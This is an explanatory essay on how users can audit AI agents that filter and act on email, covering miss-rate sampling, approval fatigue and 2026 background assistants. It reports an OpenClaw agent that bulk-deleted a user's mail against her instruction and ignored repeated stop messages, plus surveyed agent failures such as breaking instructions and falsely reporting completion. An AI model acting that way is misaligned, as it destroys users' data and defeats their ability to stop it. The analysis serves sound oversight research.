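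Whether 3,700 is a lot depends on how many relevant emails the software found. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) that a low miss rate can hide poor recall when relevant items are rare. The 3% limit in *Cerebras* would be far too loose for the consultant's inbox. An agent could meet that limit while discarding 110 of her 120 daily messages, including more than half of the 6 that matter.

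She also can't avoid reading discards by studying the flagged messages more carefully. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labelling selected items, however many, can't put a useful limit on what a filter missed. They also show that ruling out a smaller number of misses takes a larger sample. Halving that number takes about twice as much reading.

### Ten discards a day

Misses make up 0.27% of the discards in the running example. If the consultant reads 10 random discards a day, she finds 10 × 0.0027 = 0.027 misses a day, or about one every 37 days.

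The table shows what she could conclude, with 95% confidence, if she found no important messages in a sample of the discards. She knows that the agent flags 5.7 important messages a day. A miss rate of 1% would mean 1.1 misses among 110.5 discards a day, so recall would be 5.7 / (5.7 + 1.1), or 84%. The last column gives the chance that her agent, whose true recall is 95%, would produce a sample with no misses.

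| Discards read, none important | Days needed | Miss rate at most | Recall at least | Chance of an empty sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 63% | 76% |
| 300 | 30 | 1% | 84% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.3% | 95% | 7% |

After ten days without finding a miss, she still can't rule out that the agent misses more than a third of her important mail. Confirming that it catches 95% of that mail would take over three months, and she would probably find a miss before then even if it does.

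Small random samples are better at revealing a sharp decline, which the flagged messages alone might not show. Suppose an update cuts the agent's recall to 50%, so it misses 3 important messages a day. If she read ten random discards a day for two weeks, she would have a 98% chance of finding at least one miss, and would find three or four on average. With the original agent, her chance of finding any would be 32%.

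### Reading where misses are likely

To catch individual messages in time, she needs a targeted sample of discards that are more likely than most to be mistakes. Messages that scored just below the agent's threshold are good candidates. So are messages from new senders, because Lucca's agent often couldn't work out a new sender's relationship to the owner. The agent could also include messages that it gave contradictory labels.

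Suppose 15 of the day's 110.5 discards are of these kinds, and they contain 0.18 of the 0.3 misses. At ten seconds each, she reads them in two and a half minutes and finds a miss every five or six days. That is about 14 minutes of reading per miss, compared with about an hour for a random sample. If she finds these messages early enough to prevent any harm, the agent is worth using as long as she loses less than about 117 minutes, on average, to each remaining miss. Without the targeted sample, the limit was 55 minutes.

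These figures assume an invented concentration of misses, and an agent's designer would have to measure the real one. She also can't use a targeted sample to estimate how much the agent misses overall. In this example, 1.2% of the targeted messages are important, more than four times the rate among all discards. A targeted sample with no important messages could mislead her in the other direction, because it leaves out mistakes the agent made confidently. If the agent has wrongly learned that an old friend is a salesman, it may give his messages very low scores and never show them to her as borderline.

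She could read 15 targeted messages and 10 random ones in about four minutes a day. She would catch some of that day's misses in the targeted sample, and she would notice from the random sample if the agent became much worse.

### What the consultant has to do without

In *Da Silva Moore*, the plaintiffs' lawyers had a strong reason to look for relevant emails among those the software discarded, and a judge could order more training if they found some. Only the consultant has a reason to check what her agent discards, and she has to decide for herself how many misses are too many.

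A lawsuit usually has a fixed collection of documents, but her mail changes every day, and her agent may change too. The guarantees in Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari hold only if the filter is fixed before anyone looks at the labels used to audit it. If the agent learns from her corrections or gets an update, her earlier samples apply to a version she no longer uses. A sample collected over 100 days could easily cover several versions.

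Timing also matters more in an inbox. A relevant email found in MSL's discard sample is still useful as evidence, but the client's request to move a call to this afternoon is useless if the consultant finds it tomorrow. She would have to read her samples the same day, probably more than once.

She may also overlook the messages she is checking for. Grossman and Cormack cite research showing that people searching for something by eye make more errors when it is rare, and important messages are very rare among those her agent discards. If she checks a random sample of ten a day but overlooks one in four of the important ones, she will find a miss every 49 days instead of every 37, and the agent will seem better than it is. An agent could make checking easier by listing borderline messages at the end of its daily summary, but she would probably skip them on her busiest days, when she relies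 on the agent most.

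## An inbox deletion, and how people supervise agents that act

Lawyers can check discarded documents weeks later because the documents still exist. When an agent deletes mail, its user may not be able to check it later, so she has to prevent a bad deletion or stop it in time. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta (work on making AI systems do what people intend), tried to use her phone to stop an agent that was deleting her email, and couldn't. Records of many other users show that people approve almost everything an agent asks to do, and that they check fewer steps in advance as they gain experience. That can be sensible, but only if they can still spot a mistake in time to act on it.

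### What happened to Yue's inbox

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer, in her case a Mac mini. It can handle mail and messages and run commands on the machine. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that she had tried it on a test inbox for weeks and it had worked well. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she then asked the agent to look at her real inbox too, while it was archiving old mail from other accounts. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "Don't action until I tell you to," in a message that she later posted and Willison (2026) reproduced.

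A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window has to hold the user's instructions and every email the agent reads. When it fills up, OpenClaw replaces the older text with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Yue wrote that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

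The agent then began removing mail in bulk. Yue's screenshot, which Willison describes, includes a command to trash everything from before 15 February except a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, in different words each time, but it carried on. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down every process on it.

Accounts of the damage differ. A speaker quoted by Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, said the agent had deleted her entire inbox. In a message that appears in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. Hundreds seems more likely than the entire inbox,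 since the command in the screenshot spared recent mail. People can also usually recover trashed messages for a while.

The cause isn't certain either. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just repeated the instruction, so this reply doesn't rule out her explanation that the summary had dropped it. Yue had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out. Compaction is still the most likely explanation, because other OpenClaw users have reported losing information the same way.

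### A good record on the wrong inbox

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and wrote that weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Her evidence that the agent worked came only from an inbox that couldn't expose this fault.

Suppose she had thought her agent was equally likely to keep an instruction through compaction or lose it. Both kinds of agent behave identically on an inbox too small to trigger compaction. In the earlier calculation about ten quiet days, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ would both be 100%, so the chance that her agent is the safe kind would stay at 50% whether she tested it for a day or a year. She could learn from the trial whether the agent's suggestions were sensible for a small amount of mail, but not what it would do when its context window filled up.

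People who see a machine fail at something easy tend to doubt it at harder tasks. Yue saw an agent succeed at an easy task and inferred that it would succeed at a harder one. Both inferences work fairly well with people. A human assistant who has waited for approval every day for weeks won't forget to wait just because today's pile is bigger.

The consultant could make the same mistake by trying an agent on a week of newsletters and then giving it five years of client mail. She would be safer letting the agent read her real inbox but not delete anything. If it then lost her instruction and tried to trash old mail, the mail program would block the deletion, and she would learn about the fault without losing any messages.

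Yue gave her instruction only in the conversation. Tom's Hardware explains that a rule in OpenClaw's memory file would have survived compaction, and the agent did add one afterwards. That is an improvement, but the model still has to apply the rule, whereas an agent that was never given permission to delete mail can't delete it. Readers also told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but her messages were longer than that. An emergency override is not much use if people have to remember its exact wording while the agent is deleting their mail.

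### Approving less and interrupting more

Incidents like Yue's attract attention because they went wrong, so they can't show how people normally supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a broader view, based on the company's records of Claude Code, an agent for writing software. When Anthropic gathered the data, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically.

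| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with everything approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn.

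Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also interprets the figures to mean that people oversee agents differently as they gain experience, but don't stop overseeing them. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. This gives the interpretation some support, because it suggests that many users were following the work.

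The figures don't show that experienced users catch the mistakes that matter, though. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, but once they turn off approval requests, they can only interrupt, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if nobody watched more carefully. The experienced users are also unusual. They had all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who didn't trust the agent had probably left long before that.

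### How carefully people read the requests

A less flattering explanation is approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they start approving them without reading. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. A better measure is how many of the harmful requests people catch.

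Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but people who click quickly would also get through more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to promote an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands and became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

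Tiredness is only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the approval request didn't give them enough information to judge it. A request to run a short script, for example, doesn't show what the script will do. "Archive 30 messages?" also gives too little information, so the consultant couldn't answer it well however alert she was.

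People may also approve too much when they have chosen what to be asked about. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants wrote rules for what an agent could do, what it could never do and what it had to ask about. Under those rules the agent went beyond its task 148 times, and participants had approved 133 of those actions when asked. They saw fewer requests to overreach than people who had to approve actions one at a time, yet approved more of them, so the number of requests is unlikely to be the main reason they approved too much. A rule that the agent must ask first only postpones the decision, and the person may be no better able to make it later.

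Fatigue can also make it reasonable to stop approving individual steps. Reading a request is worth the time if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the request is harmful, *q* the chance that the user would then refuse it, *H* the time a harmful action would cost her and *k* the time it takes to read the request. Suppose reading takes five seconds and one request in a thousand is harmful. Someone who catches every harmful request should keep reading if each would cost her more than 83 minutes. At the testers' average of 13.6%, the break-even point is about 10 hours, and at 5% it is about 28 hours.

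A tired user therefore loses little protection by switching to interrupting the agent, and may gain some if she watches it work. But she has to see a harmful action in time and have a way to stop or undo it. Yue saw what was happening within minutes but had no working way to stop it from her phone.

### Approvals in an inbox

Suppose the consultant's agent shows her a list of the day's 110 discards and asks her to approve it. If she spotted important messages as often as the testers spotted dangerous commands, she would catch 0.04 of her 0.3 misses a day, or about one every 25 days. That would save her about ten minutes a day if each miss wastes four hours, or 24 seconds if each wastes ten minutes, so checking the list saves time overall only if she reads it faster than that. Her real rate could be higher, since she knows her clients' names, or lower, since a client's message looks less alarming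 than a dangerous command.

Interrupting won't help her either if an agent quietly archives the wrong message, because she won't see it happen. An automated check like Anthropic's would probably let that through as well. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, and archiving one message from a client is none of these. It might flag an agent that trashed hundreds of emails.

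The same blind spot affects estimates of risk. Anthropic had its model Claude rate nearly a million agent actions for risk and autonomy on a scale of 1 to 10. Monitoring email and alerting people to urgent business messages averaged 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. An unnecessary alert is fairly harmless. The main danger is that the agent will fail to send a necessary one, and a rating of its actions can't include alerts it didn't send.

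Approvals can also mislead an agent that learns from them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who build software with AI agents and surveyed another 115. How closely they supervised an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so permission systems shouldn't treat them as stable preferences. If the consultant approves twenty lists unread during a busy month, her agent may infer that she agreed with every discard. The researchers also recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. When the consultant stops the agent from archiving a newsletter, she might want to keep only that issue.

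She could probably use her attention better by approving rules. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its proposed plans, but only 3% of its individual requests. The rejections suggest that people think about a plan before accepting it, although some must reflect changes of mind. The consultant can judge a proposal to "archive everything from shops except delivery notices", and she only has to do so once.

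### The failures users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find those describing a "delegation failure". They defined this as an agent carrying out a task in a way its user didn't expect, such as exceeding the request or falsely reporting that it had finished. They excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable enough to do the task.

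The model found 4,367 such posts, containing 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. The most common was continuing without making progress (15.4%), followed by breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected course of action, such as an agreed plan (11.5%). Taking a serious step without asking, as Yue's agent did, made up 4.2%, and asking unnecessarily made up 1.2%. These are shares of complaints, mostly from people who use agents to write code, and they don't show how often each failure happens. If an attention agent misjudged an email's importance, that might not count as a failure under this definition.

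The researchers then surveyed 73 people who used agents often. Each read descriptions of five of the 23 categories of failure and rated them from 1 to 5 for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. People generally expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.61, where −1 would mean the rankings were exact opposites. Bypassing a security control, for instance, ranked as very serious and hard to spot.

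That resembles the difference between misses and false alarms in an inbox, but the ratings are opinions, and one rating may have influenced the other. People might consider a failure serious because they wouldn't notice it. Also, only 14 to 17 people rated each category.

The survey also found that people remember failures poorly. Before seeing any descriptions, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure that met the definition. Of the 16 people later asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody in the study had mentioned it unprompted. If the consultant judges her agent by the mistakes that come to mind, she will probably leave out many she noticed at the time, as well as all those she didn't.

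### Whether living through a failure makes people more willing

People who had experienced a kind of failure were more willing to go on delegating than those who had only read about it. The table shows how the second group's ratings differed from the first group's, in points on the five-point scales.

| Rater's experience of the failure | Ratings | Seriousness | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate |
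|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had lived through it | 187 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Had not, but found it plausible | 114 | +0.60 | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| Found it implausible | 64 | +0.84 | −0.34 (could be chance) | −0.98 |

This looks like the opposite of what happened in the 2015 forecasting experiments, where people became less willing to use a model after seeing its errors. Selection could explain the difference, because Mittal and colleagues deliberately recruited frequent users, so their survey left out anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure.

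Suppose 100 people experience an agent failure. Sixty stop using agents and would rate their willingness to delegate at 1.5 out of 5. The other forty continue and rate theirs at 4, so the average for all 100 is 2.5. If people who never had the failure average 3, the failure lowered willingness by half a point overall. But a survey of current users would miss the sixty who stopped, so the failure would appear to have raised willingness by a full point.

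The result probably isn't just due to enthusiasts having used agents more and seen more go wrong, because each person in the survey rated several failures and the analysis allowed for some people being more willing to delegate in general. Selection could still affect the result, though, because people who still use agents may have met only mild versions of each failure, while those who had only read about it may have imagined a worse one.

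Another explanation, from Mittal and colleagues, is that people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to one they have experienced. Experience may also have taught some participants how to respond when an agent fails. One participant discarded an agent's unwanted changes, redid the work and began checking every later change before accepting it. The participant rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

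Researchers can't tell from the survey how much of the gap comes from selection. To find out, they would have to follow new users from their first day and include those who quit. The forecasting experiments are better evidence of how errors first affect trust, because the researchers chose at random who would see the errors. For people who stay, the survey is the better evidence, and it suggests that many of them come to accept failures as routine.

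That attitude has its own risk. When participants described the longer-term changes they would make after a failure, the most common was to give the agent better instructions (36%). Those who had experienced a failure leaned more towards instructions and checking than towards restricting permissions, but Yue had also relied on a clear instruction.

### Regret when nothing went wrong

An agent can also upset its user while doing the job well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including finding a payment deadline, planning a schedule and emailing a professor. The paper describes "delegation regret", a user's unhappiness that the agent did something she wouldn't have authorised, even if it did it well. The students expressed this regret when the agent acted without first showing them what it was about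 to do, even when they rated the result a success.

Students trusted the agent least with emailing the professor (3.10 out of 5), and this was also the task for which they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). They didn't react the same way to having it check that an assignment was ready to submit, which had higher stakes but an answer they could verify themselves. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action can't be undone and other people will see it.

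With only one email task, the study can't separate the effects of those two properties from each other or from the awkwardness of writing to a professor. The students were also using a test account, so they had no real relationship at risk and might have wanted even more control over their own mail. Their task included sending the email, so they had asked for that result, but they still wanted to see the message before it went out.

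If the pattern holds for attention agents, the consultant will want to approve replies but will care much less about approving what the agent archives, since she can undo archiving and nobody else sees it. She is right to want to approve replies, but an agent that asks permission only where she would feel regret would not help her catch important messages it archives by mistake.

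## The proactive assistants of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all offering assistants that work in the background across a person's accounts. These assistants generally ask before sending a message or spending money, much as the students wanted when they had an agent email a professor. But they don't ask before leaving an email out of the morning's summary. Apple had already had trouble with a simpler version of the same job.

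### Apple's notification summaries

In late 2024, Apple began using AI to condense stacks of iPhone notifications into a line or two. That December, the BBC complained about a summary of its news alerts that falsely said Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. The same summary correctly covered two other stories, from Syria and South Korea. In January, another summary named Luke Littler as world darts champion before he had played the final.

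Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps that month and put the remaining summaries in italics to set them apart. News summaries came back with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users now choose which kinds of app to summarise, and the news option carries a warning that a summary may change the meaning of a headline.

Apple's priority notifications, which arrived in spring 2025, caused less trouble. The feature groups the alerts that seem most important at the top of the lock screen and leaves the rest underneath, so a wrong choice usually makes the user scroll a little further.

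The BBC could prove the mistake about Mangione because it had written the original headline, and it had a reputation to protect. But a landlord who emails the consultant about her lease renewal never sees the agent's summary, so only the consultant could complain, and she would first have to read the original. The BBC was also complaining about something the summary had added. If the summary had instead dropped one of the three stories, probably nobody would have noticed.

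### What the four assistants read and raise

| Assistant | Available | What it works with | How it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse | US, since 8 September | Email, calendar, health information | Morning summaries and live pages that the user sets up |
| OpenAI's dots | Pro subscribers since September, Plus since 2 December | Connected apps and websites | Messages in ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's Duet | US waitlist, since 21 October | Connected apps | A morning brief, then messages during the day |
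| Google's Gemini Spark, now Tasks | Free in the US, since November | Gmail, Docs, Slides, Calendar | Results of background and scheduled tasks |

Muse has the most personal material of the four. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email, calendar or health information on command. According to Foroudian's *Meta Muse* (2026), it also keeps working while the user is offline. Google's assistant works in the background too, but Begeek's *Gemini Spark* (2026) warns that it needs human supervision to avoid errors. Google has since renamed the assistant Tasks and made it free in the United States, according to Europa Press's *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (2026).

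A dot can take on an ongoing task, such as watching an internet bill, flagging a price rise and looking for a better deal (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

Assignments like these go beyond sorting mail. In another of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices, without needing a message about it, that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The consultant could in principle read all 110 discarded emails and count the misses, but nobody can list every price drop or flat to rent that a dot might have mentioned. For such jobs, there is no obvious total against which to measure the dot's recall, and no set of discards to sample.

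How often an assistant checks matters as much as how well it judges. Suppose a client emails at noon to ask for a call at three. A daily morning brief would report the email the next day, while an assistant that checked the inbox every hour would find it after half an hour on average. Anthropic describes Duet as keeping tabs on connected apps throughout the day, which suggests checks closer to hourly than daily, but that description is too vague for someone whose clients expect an answer within the hour.

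The companies are also vague about how their assistants decide what to raise. Priorities weighed the harm of waiting against the harm of interrupting, and Priority Inbox compared a probability with a threshold. Anthropic attributes Duet's choices to the judgment of its model, Claude Opus 5.5, while OpenAI and Meta emphasise learning from the user. A language model can take account of things that no feature list would cover, such as a client's clear annoyance in a polite email, but users will find it harder to predict what the model will leave out.

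Anthropic says Duet can misjudge what is urgent, according to *What Claude Duet means for your workday* (Owen, 2026), an explainer based on a report in The Verge. Owen advises users to start with low-stakes tasks and keep checking what the agent puts first. The warning is fair but hard to act on without an error rate, because an agent that misses something urgent every week needs much more checking than one that does so once a year. None of the four companies appears to have published recall or precision figures for these products.

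### What a quiet afternoon means

Anthropic says Duet messages its user "only when something needs your attention". People will like this, since they notice false alarms most. It also means that if the consultant hears nothing all afternoon, she will assume nothing has come up, much as people in Parasuraman's experiments relied on a green "OK" light that stayed on when the monitor missed a fault.

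Suppose two of the six important messages in the running example usually arrive in the afternoon, and the agent misses 5% of important messages. If the misses are random, the agent will miss at least one message on about one afternoon in ten. An afternoon without alerts is no safer than a busy one, because the number of messages the agent misses is unrelated to the number it flags. A freelance editor may find that acceptable, but a lawyer waiting for a court order should still check the inbox.

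### Approving actions and approving omissions

Duet has the most detailed approval rules. *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Duet asks before actions such as sending a potentially sensitive message, making a payment or deleting information. The request shows the proposed action, who will receive the result and the content. The user must approve every payment and every new account. Duet may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or use someone else's account, even if the user agrees.

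A separate automated check assesses whether each action matches what the user wants. It runs outside the model that does the work, so hidden instructions on a web page can't easily manipulate it, and nothing the agent reads can answer an approval request on the user's behalf. Yue's agent had no such barrier when it began removing her mail. Under Duet's rules, an agent that lost an instruction to wait would still have to ask before deleting anything.

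The other companies set similar limits. Schenck (2026) reports in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Muse plans a job itself and carries out the plan once the user authorises it, while a second agent, Sentinel, looks for actions the user hasn't approved. Foroudian lists sending emails and making purchases among the things Muse asks about. A dot starts the refund request for the television only once the user approves, and Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need approval.

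All of these rules apply only when the assistant is about to act. When Duet leaves the client's email out of the morning brief, it doesn't send a message, spend money or delete anything, so there is no recipient or content to show the user, and the automated check has no action to compare with her wishes.

Adding omissions to the list of things that need approval can't close this gap. An agent can't ask whether to leave out a message without bringing it up, and if it asked about all 110 discards a day, the consultant would be reading her whole inbox again. She can only approve a rule in advance, such as "leave out delivery notices", or check afterwards what the agent left out.

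Approval requests also use up the attention that the agent is meant to save. Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue" and says it will keep adjusting how often Duet requests approval. Fewer requests would help, but the remaining ones would still be about actions.

The protection therefore doesn't match the potential harm. The agent needs the user's consent to ask the shop for a $300 refund, even though the user could probably withdraw a mistaken request with an apology. But it can leave out the client's email without consent, which could lose the consultant an afternoon's work or the client. There is good reason to guard actions first, because a bad payment can be ruinous and wouldn't have happened without the agent, while the user might have overlooked the email anyway. Still, a user whose agent asks permission for small things may assume that it asks about everything important.

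### Looking at what was left out

Users can usually find the messages these assistants don't mention, because the assistants connect to accounts people already have. An email Duet leaves out of its brief is still in Gmail unless someone has moved it. In that respect, the new assistants are more like Priority Inbox than like the archiving agent in the running example.

Gmail showed "Everything else" further down the same page, so users passed it every day, but a brief arrives in another app. If the consultant reads the brief and never opens Gmail, she won't see the email it left out, just as if it had been archived. Her change of habit would then turn the ranking into a filter, even though the agent hasn't moved the email and no setting has changed.

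The companies do let users see the agent's work. Duet has a task list where people can review its progress and give new instructions. According to Kerns (2026) in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, Google's app has a "Scheduled" page that shows current, past and ongoing tasks. OpenAI's help index, *ChatGPT*, lists an article about what a dot can access and when it needs approval, and another about connecting apps and managing tasks.

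A list of tasks might show that the agent prepared the brief at seven o'clock, as it should have, but it would not show the client's email, which was never a task. To find the email, the consultant would need a list of the messages that the agent read and decided not to mention. It is unclear whether any of the four assistants offers such a list as a standard feature.

She could ask for one, since these agents follow written instructions. "Every evening, list the emails from real people that you didn't mention today" would take her a minute to write. This should catch messages that the agent classified as personal but rated as unimportant. Like a list of borderline messages, it would still leave out an email from an old friend if the agent had classified him as a salesman, so she would also have to pick some messages from the inbox herself and check them.

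### What people say they would hand over

A survey published in November 2026, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), asked 289 American adults who had used AI before about agents of this kind. It described 45 tasks that an AI agent could do, five in each of nine areas of life, from travel to mental health. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from every area and said, among other things, how much of it they would want automated and how far they would trust an AI agent, a human worker or a team of both to do it.

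Communication drew the most requests for complete automation, from about 73 of the 289 people (25.3%). Willingness to delegate was also high for travel, but lower for mental health, physical health and professional work.

This result conflicts less than it seems to with the experiments in which people kept personal matters to themselves. In Schaap and Bosse's dating experiment, having the final say mattered a great deal, and the students who used OpenClaw wanted to see the email to their professor before it went out. The 25.3% does not estimate how many people want an attention agent, because the communication tasks covered more than sorting messages and only about 58 people judged each one. In nearly three-quarters of the answers, people also wanted something less than complete automation. Participants often wrote that they wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved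 or kept the final decision.

A real inbox doesn't fit into one of the nine areas either. The consultant's mail is all communication, but some of it is also professional, some is about money and some is from her doctor. Someone who would happily automate "communication" might not want an agent to handle the message with her test results.

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. People also wanted more automation if they preferred the AI to take the lead, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted less if they thought it would make the activity less fulfilling. Concern about privacy varied a lot between areas, but it didn't predict people's preferences once the analysis accounted for the other factors.

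People rated their trust and stated their preference in the same survey, about the same imagined task, so the two answers may partly express one general feeling about the idea. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up or had a bad week with an agent to recall. Patton and Wickens found that trust is only a weak guide to reliance among people actually using automation.

The participants may also have been keener on AI than most people. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults were more worried than enthusiastic about AI in everyday life, and most wanted more say in its use.

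### A writer who stopped checking his inbox

Accounts from real users are still scarce, and the early ones come from enthusiasts rather than typical users. Until December, individuals could get a dot only with ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100, according to Keverenge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that the feature used a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use it.

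In *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler describes handing his inbox to Muse, dots and Duet at the same time. Before that, he had emptied it every day by postponing whatever he hadn't answered, and he suspects he spent more time managing email than replying to it.

At first he didn't trust the agents and kept checking the inbox himself. A few months later he was comfortable leaving it to them, largely because they seemed very good at ignoring noise and picking out what mattered. Each of the three now sends him a summary every morning. He has set up a page in Muse that lists the emails he needs to answer, with deadlines, and the replies he is waiting for. The agents decide whether an email needs an answer from him. In Lucca's test, outsiders made that judgment very differently from the owner.

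Yet he rejects every reply the agents draft. The drafts aren't bad, he writes, but he wants to know what goes out in his name and what he might be signing up for, and he finds reviewing them tedious.

Siegler's experience fits several of the experiments. People's loss of confidence in imperfect forecasts suggested that some users would pay for agents and still do the reading themselves, as he did at first. Unlike the participants in those forecasting studies, he saved himself work by delegating, and he could shape the page to suit him. He keeps control where other people will see the result and gives it up where they won't, the pattern Pochampally and colleagues found with students. One satisfied enthusiast can't show how common any of this is. He also found Google's assistant worse than the other three at the same job, so his trust doesn't extend to every agent he tries.

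Whether Siegler was right to stop checking depends on how many misses he found while he was still checking, and he doesn't say. Reading everything for a while is much better evidence of how well an agent works than a run of quiet days. If the agent in the running example had handled his mail for four weeks while he also read all of it, he would have found about eight misses.

He can't have tried the agent he now likes best for very long. Anthropic's *Release notes* date the start of the Duet preview to 21 October, five weeks before he published his account, so unless he had early access, he spent most of his "few months" with the other agents. Trust he built up with Muse may have carried over to Duet, as trust carried over between tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

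Any such trial also goes out of date. Anthropic released five Opus models between early February and late September 2026, about one every two months. If Duet moves to each new model as it appears, the agent will change before the consultant finishes the 100-day sample that would confirm a recall of 95%.

### Using one agent to check another

Siegler runs three agents because he is comparing products, but the arrangement could also help him to estimate what each one misses. Suppose the consultant uses two agents for twenty days, during which 120 important messages arrive. The first agent catches 95% of them (114) and the second catches 90% (108). She doesn't know the total, only what each agent flagged. If the agents make their mistakes independently, they both catch 90% of 114, or about 103. She can then estimate the total:

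important messages ≈ (caught by the first × caught by the second) / caught by both

This gives 114 × 108 / 102.6 = 120, so she would correctly infer that the first agent missed about six. Biologists count fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many of the marked fish turn up in the next.

The method fails if the agents miss the same messages, which is likely when both are language models reading the same text. Suppose the second agent overlooks all six messages that the first one did, plus six others. It then catches 108, all of which the first also caught, and the estimate is 114 × 108 / 108 = 114. She would conclude that the first agent had missed nothing. If the second agent regularly finds important messages that the first left out, the first is unreliable, but close agreement between them is only weak evidence that the first is reliable.

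A second agent also means a second subscription and another company with access to her mail. Reading three summaries every morning could easily use up some of the time the agents save.

### When nobody takes the blame

Siegler predicts that a new excuse will become common: "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me." He is at least partly joking, and ends by telling people who haven't heard from him to blame the agent.

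The excuse works only if other people accept it. In Hüholt and Szech's experiments, some participants delegated an uncomfortable choice to hand over responsibility for it, and an agent that decides who gets a reply offers the same relief every day. A well-known writer can probably rely on the excuse, because people who want his attention will try again. The consultant takes a bigger risk, because her client can call another consultant. The excuse may also insult people, since they learn that a machine ranked them and that she never looked.

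If many people did accept it, a miss would do the user less harm, and she could reasonably check less. The burden would shift to senders, who would follow up more often or mark ordinary messages as urgent to get past the agents, which would make everyone's mail harder to sort.

### Whose priorities the agent serves

Even an agent that judges relevance accurately might serve someone other than its user. Wheeler and colleagues raise the possibility that a provider could tune a competent agent to its own engagement or commercial goals, and note that little is known about how ordinary people think about this when deciding whether to adopt one.

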